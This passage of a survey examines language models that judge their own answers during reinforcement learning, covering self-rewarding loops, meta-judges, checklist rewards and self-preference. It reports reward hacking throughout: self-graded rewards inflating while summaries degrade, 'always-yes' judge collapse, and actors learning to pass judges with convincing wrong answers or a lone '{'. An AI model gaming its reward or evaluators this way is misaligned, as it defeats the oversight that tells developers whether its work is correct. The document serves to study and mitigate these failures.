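The meta-judge also developed a bias. It chose the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time at first, and 98% of the time after one round of training. As a result, the judge learned to give higher scores. Its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers apart. The team trained the judge in only the first two rounds and trained just the actor in the last two.

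A meta-judge with the same weights as the judge has no outside standard to correct it. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a survey of later work, still lists shared biases as an unsolved problem, along with cost and sensitivity to prompt wording.

### Three kinds of data in one loop

URPO, the method of Lu and colleagues, keeps an outside standard for the judge throughout training. It mixes three kinds of data:

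- **Problems with checkable answers.** These are about 105,000 maths problems and 14,000 coding problems. The model writes answers, and a program rewards the correct ones.
- **Preference data.** Each example has a prompt and several answers whose ranking is already known, from people or from other models. The model scores the answers, and its reward depends on how well its scores match the known ranking.
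- **Open-ended prompts.** There are 180,000 of these, with no answer key and no ranking. The rewards are the model's own scores for its eight answers.

GRPO can train on all three because each produces a group of outputs with a number attached to each output. For the preference data, that number is Kendall's τ (tau), a standard measure of agreement between two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ number of pairs

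Suppose answer A is known to be better than B, and B better than C. They make three pairs: A and B, A and C, and B and C.

| Model's scores for A, B and C | Right order | Wrong order | Tied | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9, 6, 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 9, 5, 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4, 7, 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 |

The model writes eight such judgments of the same answers, and their τ values are the group's rewards in GRPO.

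Training starts with a 100-step warm-up on only the first two kinds of data, so that the model learns to judge before its scores are used to train the actor. Training then adds the open-ended prompts but keeps the preference data, so the model keeps learning to judge from known rankings. The model gets no reward for scoring its own answers, because there is nothing to check those scores against.

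This design avoids one problem with the meta-judge, because under GRPO, adding a point to every answer's score in a group has no effect on training. Scores that bunch together at the top would still be a problem because they lead to ties. The spacing between scores also affects training on open-ended prompts, although τ rewards only the correct order.

### URPO against a separate judge

Lu and colleagues compared URPO with GRPO training that used a separate generative judge. They trained that judge on the preference data and then froze it. They repeated the comparison from four starting models:

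| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, separate judge | AlpacaEval 2, URPO | AIME, separate judge | AIME, URPO | Maths average, separate judge | Maths average, URPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.24 | 44.84 | 12.08 | 16.46 | 32.66 | 35.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned first | 39.38 | 42.36 | 9.17 | 11.04 | 31.64 | 31.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.77 | 39.25 | 22.50 | 21.25 | 39.75 | 39.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with extra reasoning data | 36.15 | 41.49 | 3.96 | 5.00 | 26.42 | 27.43 |

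URPO scored between 2.5 and 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than training with a separate judge, whichever model it started from. The maths results are less consistent. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, URPO scored 16.46 on AIME, a hard American school maths competition, against 12.08 with the separate judge. The test covers 60 problems with eight attempts at each, so these scores correspond to 79 and 58 correct attempts out of 480. Starting from Qwen3-8B, training with the separate judge did slightly better on AIME and on the maths average. Starting from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, it did better on two of the individual maths tests, including school word problems (90.37 against 87.79).

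Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.61 on AlpacaEval 2, which tests instruction following. URPO raised that score by about three points, while using the separate judge raised it by less than one. URPO also needs a capable starting model. When the team applied reinforcement learning to the standard Llama 3.1 8B, performance collapsed, and they switched to a version with much more training on reasoning.

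Lu and colleagues also present URPO's judge as better than the separate one. On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge prefers the better of two answers, they report 85.15 for URPO and 83.55 for the separate judge. But the model that scored 85.15 is not the one that scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval 2. The two trained on different mixes of data:

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Maths average | RewardBench |
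|---|---|---|---|
| URPO, all three kinds | 44.84 | 35.66 | not reported |
| URPO, no open-ended prompts | 31.43 | 35.03 | 85.15 |
| URPO, no reasoning problems | 43.11 | 28.58 | 84.70 |
| URPO, no preference data | not reported | not reported | 62.39 |
| Separate generative judge | 42.24 | 32.66 | 83.55 |

The model that scored 85.15 was trained without open-ended prompts, so it never scored its own answers during training. Its result is therefore not evidence that a judge improves by judging itself. It also followed instructions poorly, scoring ten points lower on AlpacaEval 2 than the untrained model.

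The result also does not show that sharing weights makes a better judge, because the shared model trained on reasoning problems as well as preference data, while the separate judge had only preference data. A fair test would train the separate judge on both. Lu and colleagues conclude that reasoning problems should help a standalone judge too. Reasoning data may not explain the whole difference, since URPO still scored 84.70 without it. But these gaps are only half a point to two points, and another training run could easily change them.

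The comparison of actors has a similar problem, because only URPO's actor learned from the preference data and only its judge kept training.

Removing the preference data had a much larger effect that is easier to interpret. The model's RewardBench score fell to 62.39, only about five points above the untrained model's 57.22. Solving problems and scoring its own answers taught the model little about judging, at least when training started from a base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions.

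### Rewarding a judge for consistency

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also removes the known rankings. Its model alternates between actor and judge, and the rewards for both roles come from its own comparisons.

For each prompt, the model writes four answers, which make six pairs. It judges each pair four times, twice in each order, for 24 verdicts in total. An answer's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. To discourage long answers, a comparison counts only if the two answers' lengths are within about 20% of each other, and a shorter winner gets a higher reward.

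The wins also give an overall ranking of the four answers, which the team uses to reward the judge. A verdict gets a reward of 1 if it agrees with the ranking, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if the two answers tie. Suppose answer A ranks above answer B, and three of the four verdicts on this pair favoured A. Those three get 1 each, and the fourth gets −1. The team then uses GRPO to train the model on its answers and verdicts together.

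The starting model, Qwen3-8B, already followed instructions well. Training raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 52.4% to 59.9%, close to the 62.2% of Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large. Without the judge's reward, the win rate reached only 54.5%, so training the judge accounted for most of the gain.

It is less clear whether the judge became more accurate. Its average reward rose from 0.45 to 0.6, which means about 80% of its verdicts agreed with the overall ranking. Ou and colleagues take this as a sign of reliable judgment. However, because the ranking comes from those same verdicts, a judge that always preferred the more confident answer would also be highly consistent and earn nearly full reward. This is one reason a model's own scores can rise while its answers get worse. The better evidence for SERL is that outside judges preferred the trained model's answers,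 and GPT-4o also preferred them for news summaries and short stories.

Ou and colleagues also ran the two older methods on Qwen3-8B. The self-rewarding loop reached at best 51.3% and the version with a meta-judge 54.7%, so neither changed the model's starting score much. To exclude any outside signal, the team had removed the initial judging examples from both methods. Yuan and colleagues had found that their loop worked much worse without these examples. SERL shows that a capable model can improve with only itself as judge, but not that this works better than a separate judge, since none of the methods compared used one.

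### Do answering and judging help each other?

The main argument for sharing weights is that training a model to answer should make it better at judging, and vice versa. Yuan and colleagues compare this to the way language models already benefit from learning many tasks at once. A model often has to solve a problem to judge a solution to it, and being able to recognize a good answer helps it write one.

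Liu, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *SPARK*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that can also read images. An answer key supplied the rewards for maths answers. The team then reused the checked answers as exercises in judging, such as deciding whether an answer is right or which of two is better. They compared training on each job alone with training on both:

| Training | Average on seven maths tests | Average on four judging tests |
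|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 42.0 |
| Answering only | 55.2 | 50.0 |
| Judging only | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Both | 56.5 | 52.7 |

Training the model either to answer or to judge improved both abilities, and training it to do both worked best. The judge's verdicts did not affect the actor's reward, so these gains must have come through the shared weights. The effect of judging on answering looks robust, because all seven maths scores rose after training on judging alone. The effect of answering on judging is narrower, because more than 80% of the improvement came from one of the four tests, the maths part of a benchmark with images.

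SELF-JUDGE gives similar evidence outside maths. A model trained only on comparisons agreed with human preferences 66.5% of the time, and one also trained on the preferred answers agreed 68.3%. With a 13-billion-parameter model, adding the preferred answers raised agreement from 66.9% to 72.1%, so larger models may benefit more.

More training in judging can also make a model worse at answering. Lee and colleagues added many more comparisons, each based on a single principle such as honesty. Agreement with the preference labels rose from 80.5% to 81.6%, but the model's win rate as an actor fell from 67.4% to 59.3%. When the training examples also included a written reason for each verdict, agreement rose to 84.0% and the win rate recovered to 65.7%. The team suspects that training on too many one-token replies had shifted the model away from writing full answers.

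In SERL, training only the judge did not improve the actor, whose win rate was 51.5%, slightly below where it started. That judge learned to be consistent, though, rather than to match an outside standard.

Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, applied the SPARK method to programming with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a single adapter for all the tasks. One version trained with GRPO on the results of running its programs. The other also trained on comparisons between programs and on repairs of faulty ones. After five rounds, the first version solved 79.6% of a separate set of 164 problems, the same as before training, and the second solved 77.1%. The difference is about four problems in a single run and could be chance.

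Other changes were too large to dismiss. By a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, the second version had moved 34 times as far from the original model as the first. The average length of the programs in its GRPO training fell from 185 tokens to 95. However, the extra training gave repair 20 times the weight of comparison, and the team left out right-or-wrong judging. So the experiment is mostly evidence of the risk of adding repair tasks to a shared adapter, and it provides little evidence about judging.

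The case for transfer between judging and answering is strongest in maths, where judging an answer requires much the same reasoning as finding one. It is weaker for open-ended writing, where a model can learn to give a quick preference without practising the skills it needs to write well.

A second argument is that a shared judge improves along with the actor, while a frozen one may fall behind. However, Lee and colleagues found that the frozen copy worked slightly better as a judge than the live model, with win rates of 44.9% and 42.4%. A frozen judge gives steady rewards, and one stage of training may be too short for it to become outdated. They also repeated the stage several times, each time using a frozen copy of the improved model as the new judge. The answers kept improving, though by less each time, and the model kept its ability to judge. The self-rewarding loop also replaces its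 judge only between rounds.

Some evidence supports using a judge that changes continuously. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), a model that acts in simulated environments writes brief guidance before each action, and the same guidance then supplies part of the reward. When the researchers instead taught a model in advance to write guidance and used it in later reinforcement learning, the gains were unstable or did not last. They still limited the weight of the model's own reward, switching it on only after the guidance had improved and reducing it later.

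The third argument is practical, since Lu and colleagues need only one model in memory and one training job, with no earlier stage to build a reward model. Judging still takes computation. SERL needs 24 verdicts for every four answers, and the method with a meta-judge needs 77 judgments for every seven answers before it compares any of those judgments.

A model can also do only part of the judging. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), a single Qwen3-8B learns to write both the answers and the marking guide, while a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model uses the guide to score the answers.

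## Why can a model's own score rise while its answers get worse?

When the same weights both write the answers and score them, the reward can rise because the scoring has become more lenient, whereas an actor scored by a fixed judge can raise its reward only by changing its answers.

### Two ways to raise the reward

Let π(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *r*(*x*, *y*) the score it gives that answer as judge. Training tries to raise the expected reward

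*J* = E[ *r*(*x*, *y*) ]

where E is the average over answers that the model samples. Both π and *r* depend on the same weights. The gradient of *J*, the direction of change in the weights that raises *J* fastest, therefore has two parts:

∇*J* = E[ *r*(*x*, *y*) ∇ log π(*y* | *x*) ] + E[ ∇*r*(*x*, *y*) ]

The first part makes well-scored answers more likely. The second raises the scores of answers that the model already writes.

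Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and it scores the right ones 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.2. Its average reward is 0.5. That average rises to 0.65 if three quarters of its answers become right, but also if the answers stay the same and the model starts scoring wrong ones 0.5.

Only the first part can improve the answers, and only where the scores are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes how training reinforces wrong answers that a judge accepts, so reward can rise while correctness falls.

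### How leniency spreads when the reward is a constant

Most methods never compute the second part. GRPO and DPO treat the judge's score as a constant, so no gradient runs back through it to the weights that produced it.

When one model is both actor and judge, every update to the actor also changes the judge, because they share weights. Chen and Pan (2026) study this in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, which covers image generators that judge their own images. They argue that such a judge's scores always shift during training, but that the judge gets worse only if it becomes less able to rank good outputs above bad ones.

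Training increases leniency more directly if it also updates the model on its own verdicts. Suppose the verdict is "yes" or "no" and a "yes" earns a reward of 1. Reinforcement learning then makes the word "yes" itself more likely. Averaged over many samples, this update equals E[ ∇*r*(*x*, *y*) ], the second part of the gradient, even though training treats the reward as a constant.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B both to summarize a news article in one sentence and to grade its own summary. When the grade was the reward, it rose to about 0.95, while the summaries scored only about 0.05 for overlap with a reference summary. When overlap was the reward instead, the summaries scored about 0.20 on that measure.

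Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. When the model graded itself but the grades did not affect the reward, they exceeded the real scores by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grades set the reward. Self-set rewards exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20 when the task was classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where right and wrong are clearer.

If training updates only the answers, the effect on the judge depends on how the two skills overlap in the weights. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, give a formula for one small update with learning rate η. The judge's loss, a measure of its error, changes by about

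−η × (gradient of the answer loss · gradient of the judge loss)

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. An update that improves the answers then also improves the judge, which fits the transfer that Liu and colleagues found in maths. But if wrong verdicts distort the answer update enough to make the dot product negative, the update makes the judge worse, and that judge then labels the next round. The proof covers only a single update, so it shows how a collapse can begin but not that one must follow.

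### A reward made from a checklist

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Cohere, gives the most detailed example in a language model. The researchers trained the company's small Command R7B model to follow instructions such as length limits and required keywords. They tested it on IFEval, 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. The program measured the results but did not supply the reward.

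The reward came from a checklist of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight, that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for each prompt before training. If a prompt asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", the questions cover the number of bullet points, the subject and the forbidden word. A judge answers each question separately, and the basic reward is the share of "yes" verdicts. An answer that meets two of the three requirements gets a reward of 2/3 instead of zero.

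Averaging the verdicts on several checklist items cancels some of their errors. If the errors on *K* items are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4*K*). But partial credit also rewards incomplete answers, and a longer checklist does not remove that bias.

Checklists made the judges more accurate. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, had a discrimination of 0.14 when it judged whole answers and 0.59 when it judged single checklist items. For the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 0.26 and 0.57. The whole-answer figures somewhat understate the judges' accuracy, because the judges sometimes rejected an answer for its content, which the IFEval program ignores.

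The benefit of training with a checklist depended on the judge. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, Command R7B scored 84.2% on IFEval when trained with the checklist reward and 80.8% with whole-answer verdicts. With GPT-OSS-120B, whole-answer verdicts did slightly better, at 85.6% against 85.0%. A small model that judges itself is closer in ability to the weaker judge, so it should benefit from a checklist.

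### Always-yes collapse

When Command R7B judged its own answers with a checklist but no other safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues call this failure always-yes collapse, in which the judge marks nearly every item "yes", whether or not the answer satisfies it.

They name two causes. The first is correlated priors, meaning that the judge starts with the same habits and gaps as the actor. The judge may be most overconfident about the answers the actor is most likely to write, so good accuracy on a fixed test set offers little protection. The second is gradient coupling, which follows from the two-part gradient. Training can raise the reward by making the judge more permissive or by improving the answers, and nothing in it favors better answers.

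Dash and colleagues do not say whether this run trained the model on its verdicts as well as its answers. If it did, training rewarded "yes" verdicts directly; otherwise, leniency must have spread as a side effect of the answer updates. They also omitted the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which would have limited the drift.

The answers probably got worse before the judge began approving everything, while it still scored some answers above others for bad reasons. Under GRPO, a judge that approves everything gives the actor nothing to learn from, so leniency alone should stall training rather than make the answers worse. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) supports this explanation. In its tests on models with 4 billion parameters, judging errors that kept the answers in the right order did no harm.

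GRPO can also magnify the last few disagreements. Suppose seven of eight answers pass every item, and the eighth gets slightly less reward because of one mistaken "no". GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the eighth answer gets an advantage of about −2.6, however small the difference in reward. A judge that almost always answers "yes" can therefore still cause a large update to the actor in a random direction.

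A model's reward can also rise while its accuracy falls when the model writes no verdicts. In majority-vote training, an answer earns a reward if it matches the model's most common answer to that input. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes networks whose reward rose to the maximum while accuracy fell to chance, because they came to give the same answer to every input. The preference for one answer spread from task to task through shared weights. Some runs avoided this collapse, including one that started from a very confident model and kept its accuracy far above chance.

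### Remedies for a live self-judge

Dash and colleagues added three safeguards. The simplest is to ask for three or eight verdicts on each checklist item and count the item as passed if at least 75% are "yes". This reduces random error, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

The second safeguard is to train the model as a judge throughout the run. Some examples come with known labels, and the model earns a reward when its verdict matches the label. Others are replayed from the current run, with labels based on the model's own votes. With eight votes, an item is labeled positive if six or more are "yes" and negative if three or fewer are; items with four or five get no label. The replayed examples train the judge on what the actor currently writes, but only the known labels provide outside evidence. The preference data in URPO also provides outside evidence.

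The third safeguard penalizes "yes" verdicts for answers that failed at least one item. In effect, it reverses the sign of the second part of the gradient for those answers. Dash and colleagues motivate the penalty with the formula behind DPO, which gives the best actor under a given reward. Differentiating that formula's rescaling term gives a correction that lowers the scores of the actor's own answers. The penalty applies a rough version of this correction only to failed answers, because applying it everywhere would also penalize real successes.

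Even so, the algorithm penalises some correct verdicts. If an answer has the required three bullet points but uses the forbidden word, the penalty also discourages the correct "yes" for the bullet points. This may be why a heavier penalty worked less well:

| Self-judging version, after 100 steps | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89% |
| Labelled examples, three votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77% |
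| Penalty weight reduced to 0.1 | 75.56% |
| Replayed examples added | 76.27% |
| Eight votes instead of three | 77.02% |

The full method gained about three points. Each single change added less than one point, which could be chance on a test of this size. All four versions used labelled examples and the penalty, so the scores do not show how much either contributed. All four also stopped after 100 steps, while the unprotected run lasted 400, so the safeguards may prevent collapse or only delay it.

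Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no labels. They take 16 questions with answers and calculate which directions of change in the weights would most affect the model's verdicts on them. During training, they halve the part of each update that lies in those directions. This protects the judge while leaving the actor mostly free to learn, and it adds about 2.4% to training time.

In a test of the method on safety training, the model judged whether its own answers were safe, and GPT-5 measured the results. Llama-3.2-3B started with 88.6% safe answers. After three rounds, it had 45.4% with ordinary self-rewarding training and 84.4% with the method. Three stronger models that did not need the protection lost only 0.2 to 0.3 points. The method removes changes to the judge without distinguishing good ones from bad. In ordinary training of Llama-3.1-8B, about 45% of what it removed would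 have improved the judge and 40% would have damaged it.

### Is it separation or strength that helps?

Dash and colleagues also trained Command R7B with outside judges, which did not change during training. All these runs used a single verdict per item and lasted 200 steps:

| Judge | IFEval with DeepSeek-R1 checklists |
|---|---|
| The initial Command R7B | 73.83% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.00% |

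The two GPT-OSS judges produced much better actors than self-judging did, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using separate weights, because those judges were also stronger models and their runs lasted twice as long as the stabilised self-judging runs.

The initial Command R7B is the more useful comparison because it was separate from the actor without being stronger. Training against it produced neither a gain nor a collapse. Freezing the judge seems to have prevented the damage, although the unprotected live run was twice as long. Only a more capable judge produced gains. The stabilised self-judge scored 77.02% against the frozen copy's 73.83%, but only the self-judge had labelled examples and eight votes per item.

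The source of the checklist also mattered. When Command R7B wrote the checklists, training with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge reached 75.07%, and with GPT-OSS-120B 80.97%. With the true list of constraints, the same judges reached 85.90% and 86.58%, close to the 87.20% from training on the checking program. The self-judging runs used checklists from DeepSeek-R1, so they too relied on a stronger model.

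A weak judge is a problem even when it is a separate model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an actor trained against a weaker judge peaked at step 200, while one trained against a stronger judge was still improving at the end. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a separate 1.5-billion-parameter judge that had done well on a fixed accuracy test. During training, the actor learned to get a pass by writing a single character such as "{" or a long run of meaningless text, and its real performance collapsed.

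### Live and frozen judges from the same starting point

Zhu and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison for language models. They used the self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues to train Llama-3.1-8B to give safe answers. In the first round, they deliberately corrupted some of the model's verdicts and made one update. From that same updated model, they ran two more rounds with either the current model or a frozen copy of the original as judge. They did not corrupt the later verdicts, so any further decline came from the loop itself.

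| First-round verdicts that agreed with GPT-5 | Further change in safe answers, live judge | Further change, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | −1.6 points | −0.1 to 0 |
| 76.3% | −7.2 points | −0.1 to 0 |
| 72.1% | −12.8 points | −0.1 |
| 67.8% | −9.2 points | −0.4 |
| 17.0% | −48.8 points | −6.0 |

The actors learned from the same bad labels in the first round, but only the live judge greatly amplified the error. Sharing weights therefore causes harm beyond that of having a poor judge.

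A live judge can also help when it starts out accurate. Without corrupted verdicts, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with GPT-5 on 84.8% of its answers. Three rounds with the live judge raised that agreement to 91.1% and the share of safe answers from 89.9% to 92.2%. With a frozen judge, that share reached 91.5%. The difference between the two judges is small and comes from single runs, but the live judge did no harm here.

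The smaller Llama-3.2-3B started with 71.8% agreement, and its share of safe answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4% without any interference. Correcting enough of its wrong verdicts made the answers improve in the first one or two rounds instead. The quality of the verdicts therefore at least partly determined the outcome. The level of agreement needed varied with the model and the task, so 80% is not a general safety threshold.

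That may explain why some self-judging runs do well. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the much larger Qwen3-32B trained on its own grades, and GPT-4.1 then rated its answers to medical questions higher.

Developers can check the judge without labelling much data. Zhu and colleagues estimated how often the judge agreed with outside labels, using samples of the current model's answers. With 32 labels, the average estimate was 90.5% for a healthy run and 73.3% for a damaged one, close to the true values of 91.1% and 74.4%. A fixed test set could miss the decline because it does not contain the actor's latest answers.

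### Freezing the judge is not enough

An actor can learn which wrong answers its judge accepts, even when the judge is frozen and so cannot become more lenient. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B accepted 65% of the actor's wrong answers before self-judged training and 89% after one round. The actor gave about as many wrong answers as before, but they had become more convincing, including to judges from other model families.

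Chen and Pan measured both problems in image generators. The model's reward was higher the more strongly it judged that its image matched the prompt. They trained it with GRPO, using either a live or a frozen judge, and ran each version five times. On GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts, the score fell by 7.6 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 with the live one. The images still looked normal and varied, but some details were wrong, such as a van in place of a truck.

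To test whether the judge itself got worse, the team had it compare the same pairs of good and bad images throughout training. The frozen judge preferred the good image 81.2% of the time, while the live judge fell from that level to 63.0%. In these experiments, most of the lost quality came from the actor exploiting weaknesses the judge already had, and damage to the judge added to the loss.

Zhu and colleagues found much less harm with a frozen judge, perhaps because they trained for only three rounds. A frozen judge also goes out of date as the actor's outputs change. In Chen and Pan's experiment, the correlation between the frozen judge's scores and those of three outside scoring models fell from 0.76 to 0.18.

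Periodic refreshes do not necessarily solve this. Chen and Pan updated the judge between five rounds of training, using the judge's own labels for the latest images. Each refresh restored some agreement with the outside models, but the peak fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the last. Lee and colleagues had more success with refreshed copies of SELF-JUDGE, although their gains also shrank each time. A refresh based only on the model's own labels can bring the judge up to date with the actor's outputs, but it adds no outside evidence to correct old mistakes.

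The wording of the judging prompt can close some loopholes. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A frozen copy of the model judged the answers using one of four prompts, three of which the actor learned to exploit. Training with the fourth and most explicit prompt produced a gain of about 20%, as did training with a checking program. On integration problems, the same approach raised the score by 8% before progress stopped, which the team attributes to the limits of the frozen judge.

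Chen and Pan's remedy combines a frozen judge with a small amount of scoring by outside models. They let the judge change with the actor for 250 steps, so that it adapts to the early shift in outputs, and then freeze it. Freezing removed 89% of the extra harm from shared weights, but the GenEval score still fell from 49.5% to 44.9%. When the outside models also scored one image in 16, the GenEval score rose to 54.4%.

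A fuller version reached 60.2% with the same amount of outside judging, compared with 56.0% when a separate model judged every image. Its frozen judge also scores each image with several levels of added noise, which makes the reward harder to exploit. The live weights still produce scores, but only as a warning signal. When those scores drift from the frozen judge's, the system sends the images with the most inflated scores to the outside models.

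## Does a different model catch errors that a model misses in its own answers?

The usual argument for an independent judge is that a model may overlook its own mistakes because it still has the gaps in knowledge that caused them. It may also favour answers written in its own style. A different model should have neither problem, provided that it has different gaps.

### Do models favour their own answers?

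Researchers call the second tendency self-preference. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that the better a model recognised its own writing, the more it favoured that writing (described in Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*). The 2024 study used news summaries, which have no answer key, so a model might have favoured its own summaries because they really were better.

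Chen and colleagues tested this explanation on maths, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. Models that answered well also judged well and favoured themselves more, but most of that preference was deserved. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on maths problems where only one of the two answers was right, it was correct 97% of the time.

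When Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. A judge with this bias can still be accurate overall, because a strong model's answer is usually the right one when the two disagree. If its own answer were right in 96 of 100 such disagreements, a judge that always chose its own answer would be correct 96% of the time but catch none of its own errors.

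A judge may miss its own mistakes because it recognises its own work, or because the question is too hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations with a control. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and measured how strongly the judge voted for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and measured the vote again. They counted only the amount by which the first vote exceeded the second as self-preference.

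| Judge and task | Average vote for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, maths | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after the control, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. On news summarisation, the task used in the 2024 study, GPT-4 voted for other models' worse summaries more often than for its own. Some larger models still favoured their own answers by a wide margin, although the figure for Qwen2.5-72B in maths comes from only 20 problems.

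Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned before giving a verdict. But with the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning first had inconsistent effects, and some Qwen models favoured themselves more.

The control weakens the claim that judges favour their own work, but it supports the claim that judges do badly on questions they cannot answer themselves, whoever wrote the answer they are judging. When one model is both actor and judge, the questions it gets wrong as actor are largely the ones it judges worst.

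In training, a model's tendency to miss errors in its own answers matters more than self-preference. All the answers in a GRPO group come from the same actor, so if self-preference raises every score by the same amount, the increase cancels out. Self-preference does more damage in evaluation, where a judge compares answers from different models.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

An outside judge helps only if it can answer some of the questions that the actor gets wrong, or at least gets them wrong in a different way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on a second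 set of questions, most of which had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can attract unrelated models.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about two percentage points on the first set and seven on the second. On the first set, agreement was also more than five points higher when either model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher. A judge from another company is therefore somewhat less likely to share a model's mistakes, but strong models tend to make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies.

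Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the team subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would share a wrong answer on another 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3% by chance. If they agree on 75%, their similarity score is 0.28, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full version of the score uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options instead of only its top choice.

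The team then gave nine models free-text answers to difficult questions and had them judge the answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The correlation between score and similarity shrank when the team controlled for the judged model's accuracy, but it remained between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

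Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If the trend continues, independent judges for the strongest actors will become harder to find.

Differences between models also seem to help in training. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion. The larger models gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes had been less similar. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy. They note that testing whether the relationship is causal would require a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

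### Choosing among finished answers

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), a different team from URPO's, made the most direct comparison of self-judging with outside judging in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They had 21 models of up to 72 billion parameters judge answers to nine kinds of problem, including maths, logic puzzles and factual questions. For each pair of models, they calculated the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy gained by keeping only the answers the judge accepted.

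The improvement was smallest when a model judged its own answers, slightly larger when it judged answers from its own model family, and largest when it judged answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted a larger share of the wrong answers that they or their relatives had written, but a slightly smaller share of the wrong answers from other families.

Some of the difference may arise because a strong model that judges other models mostly sees answers from weaker ones, which contain more mistakes to remove. Lu and colleagues also suggest that some models already check their work before they answer. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A second check by the same model would then add little. Still, the improvement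 also shrank as the two models' answers became more alike, as expected from the argument for independence.

### Training on verdicts with a hidden answer key

All these comparisons tested judges on fixed sets of answers. During training, the actor adapts to its judge, which favors mistakes that judge misses, and an outside judge has to catch those mistakes.

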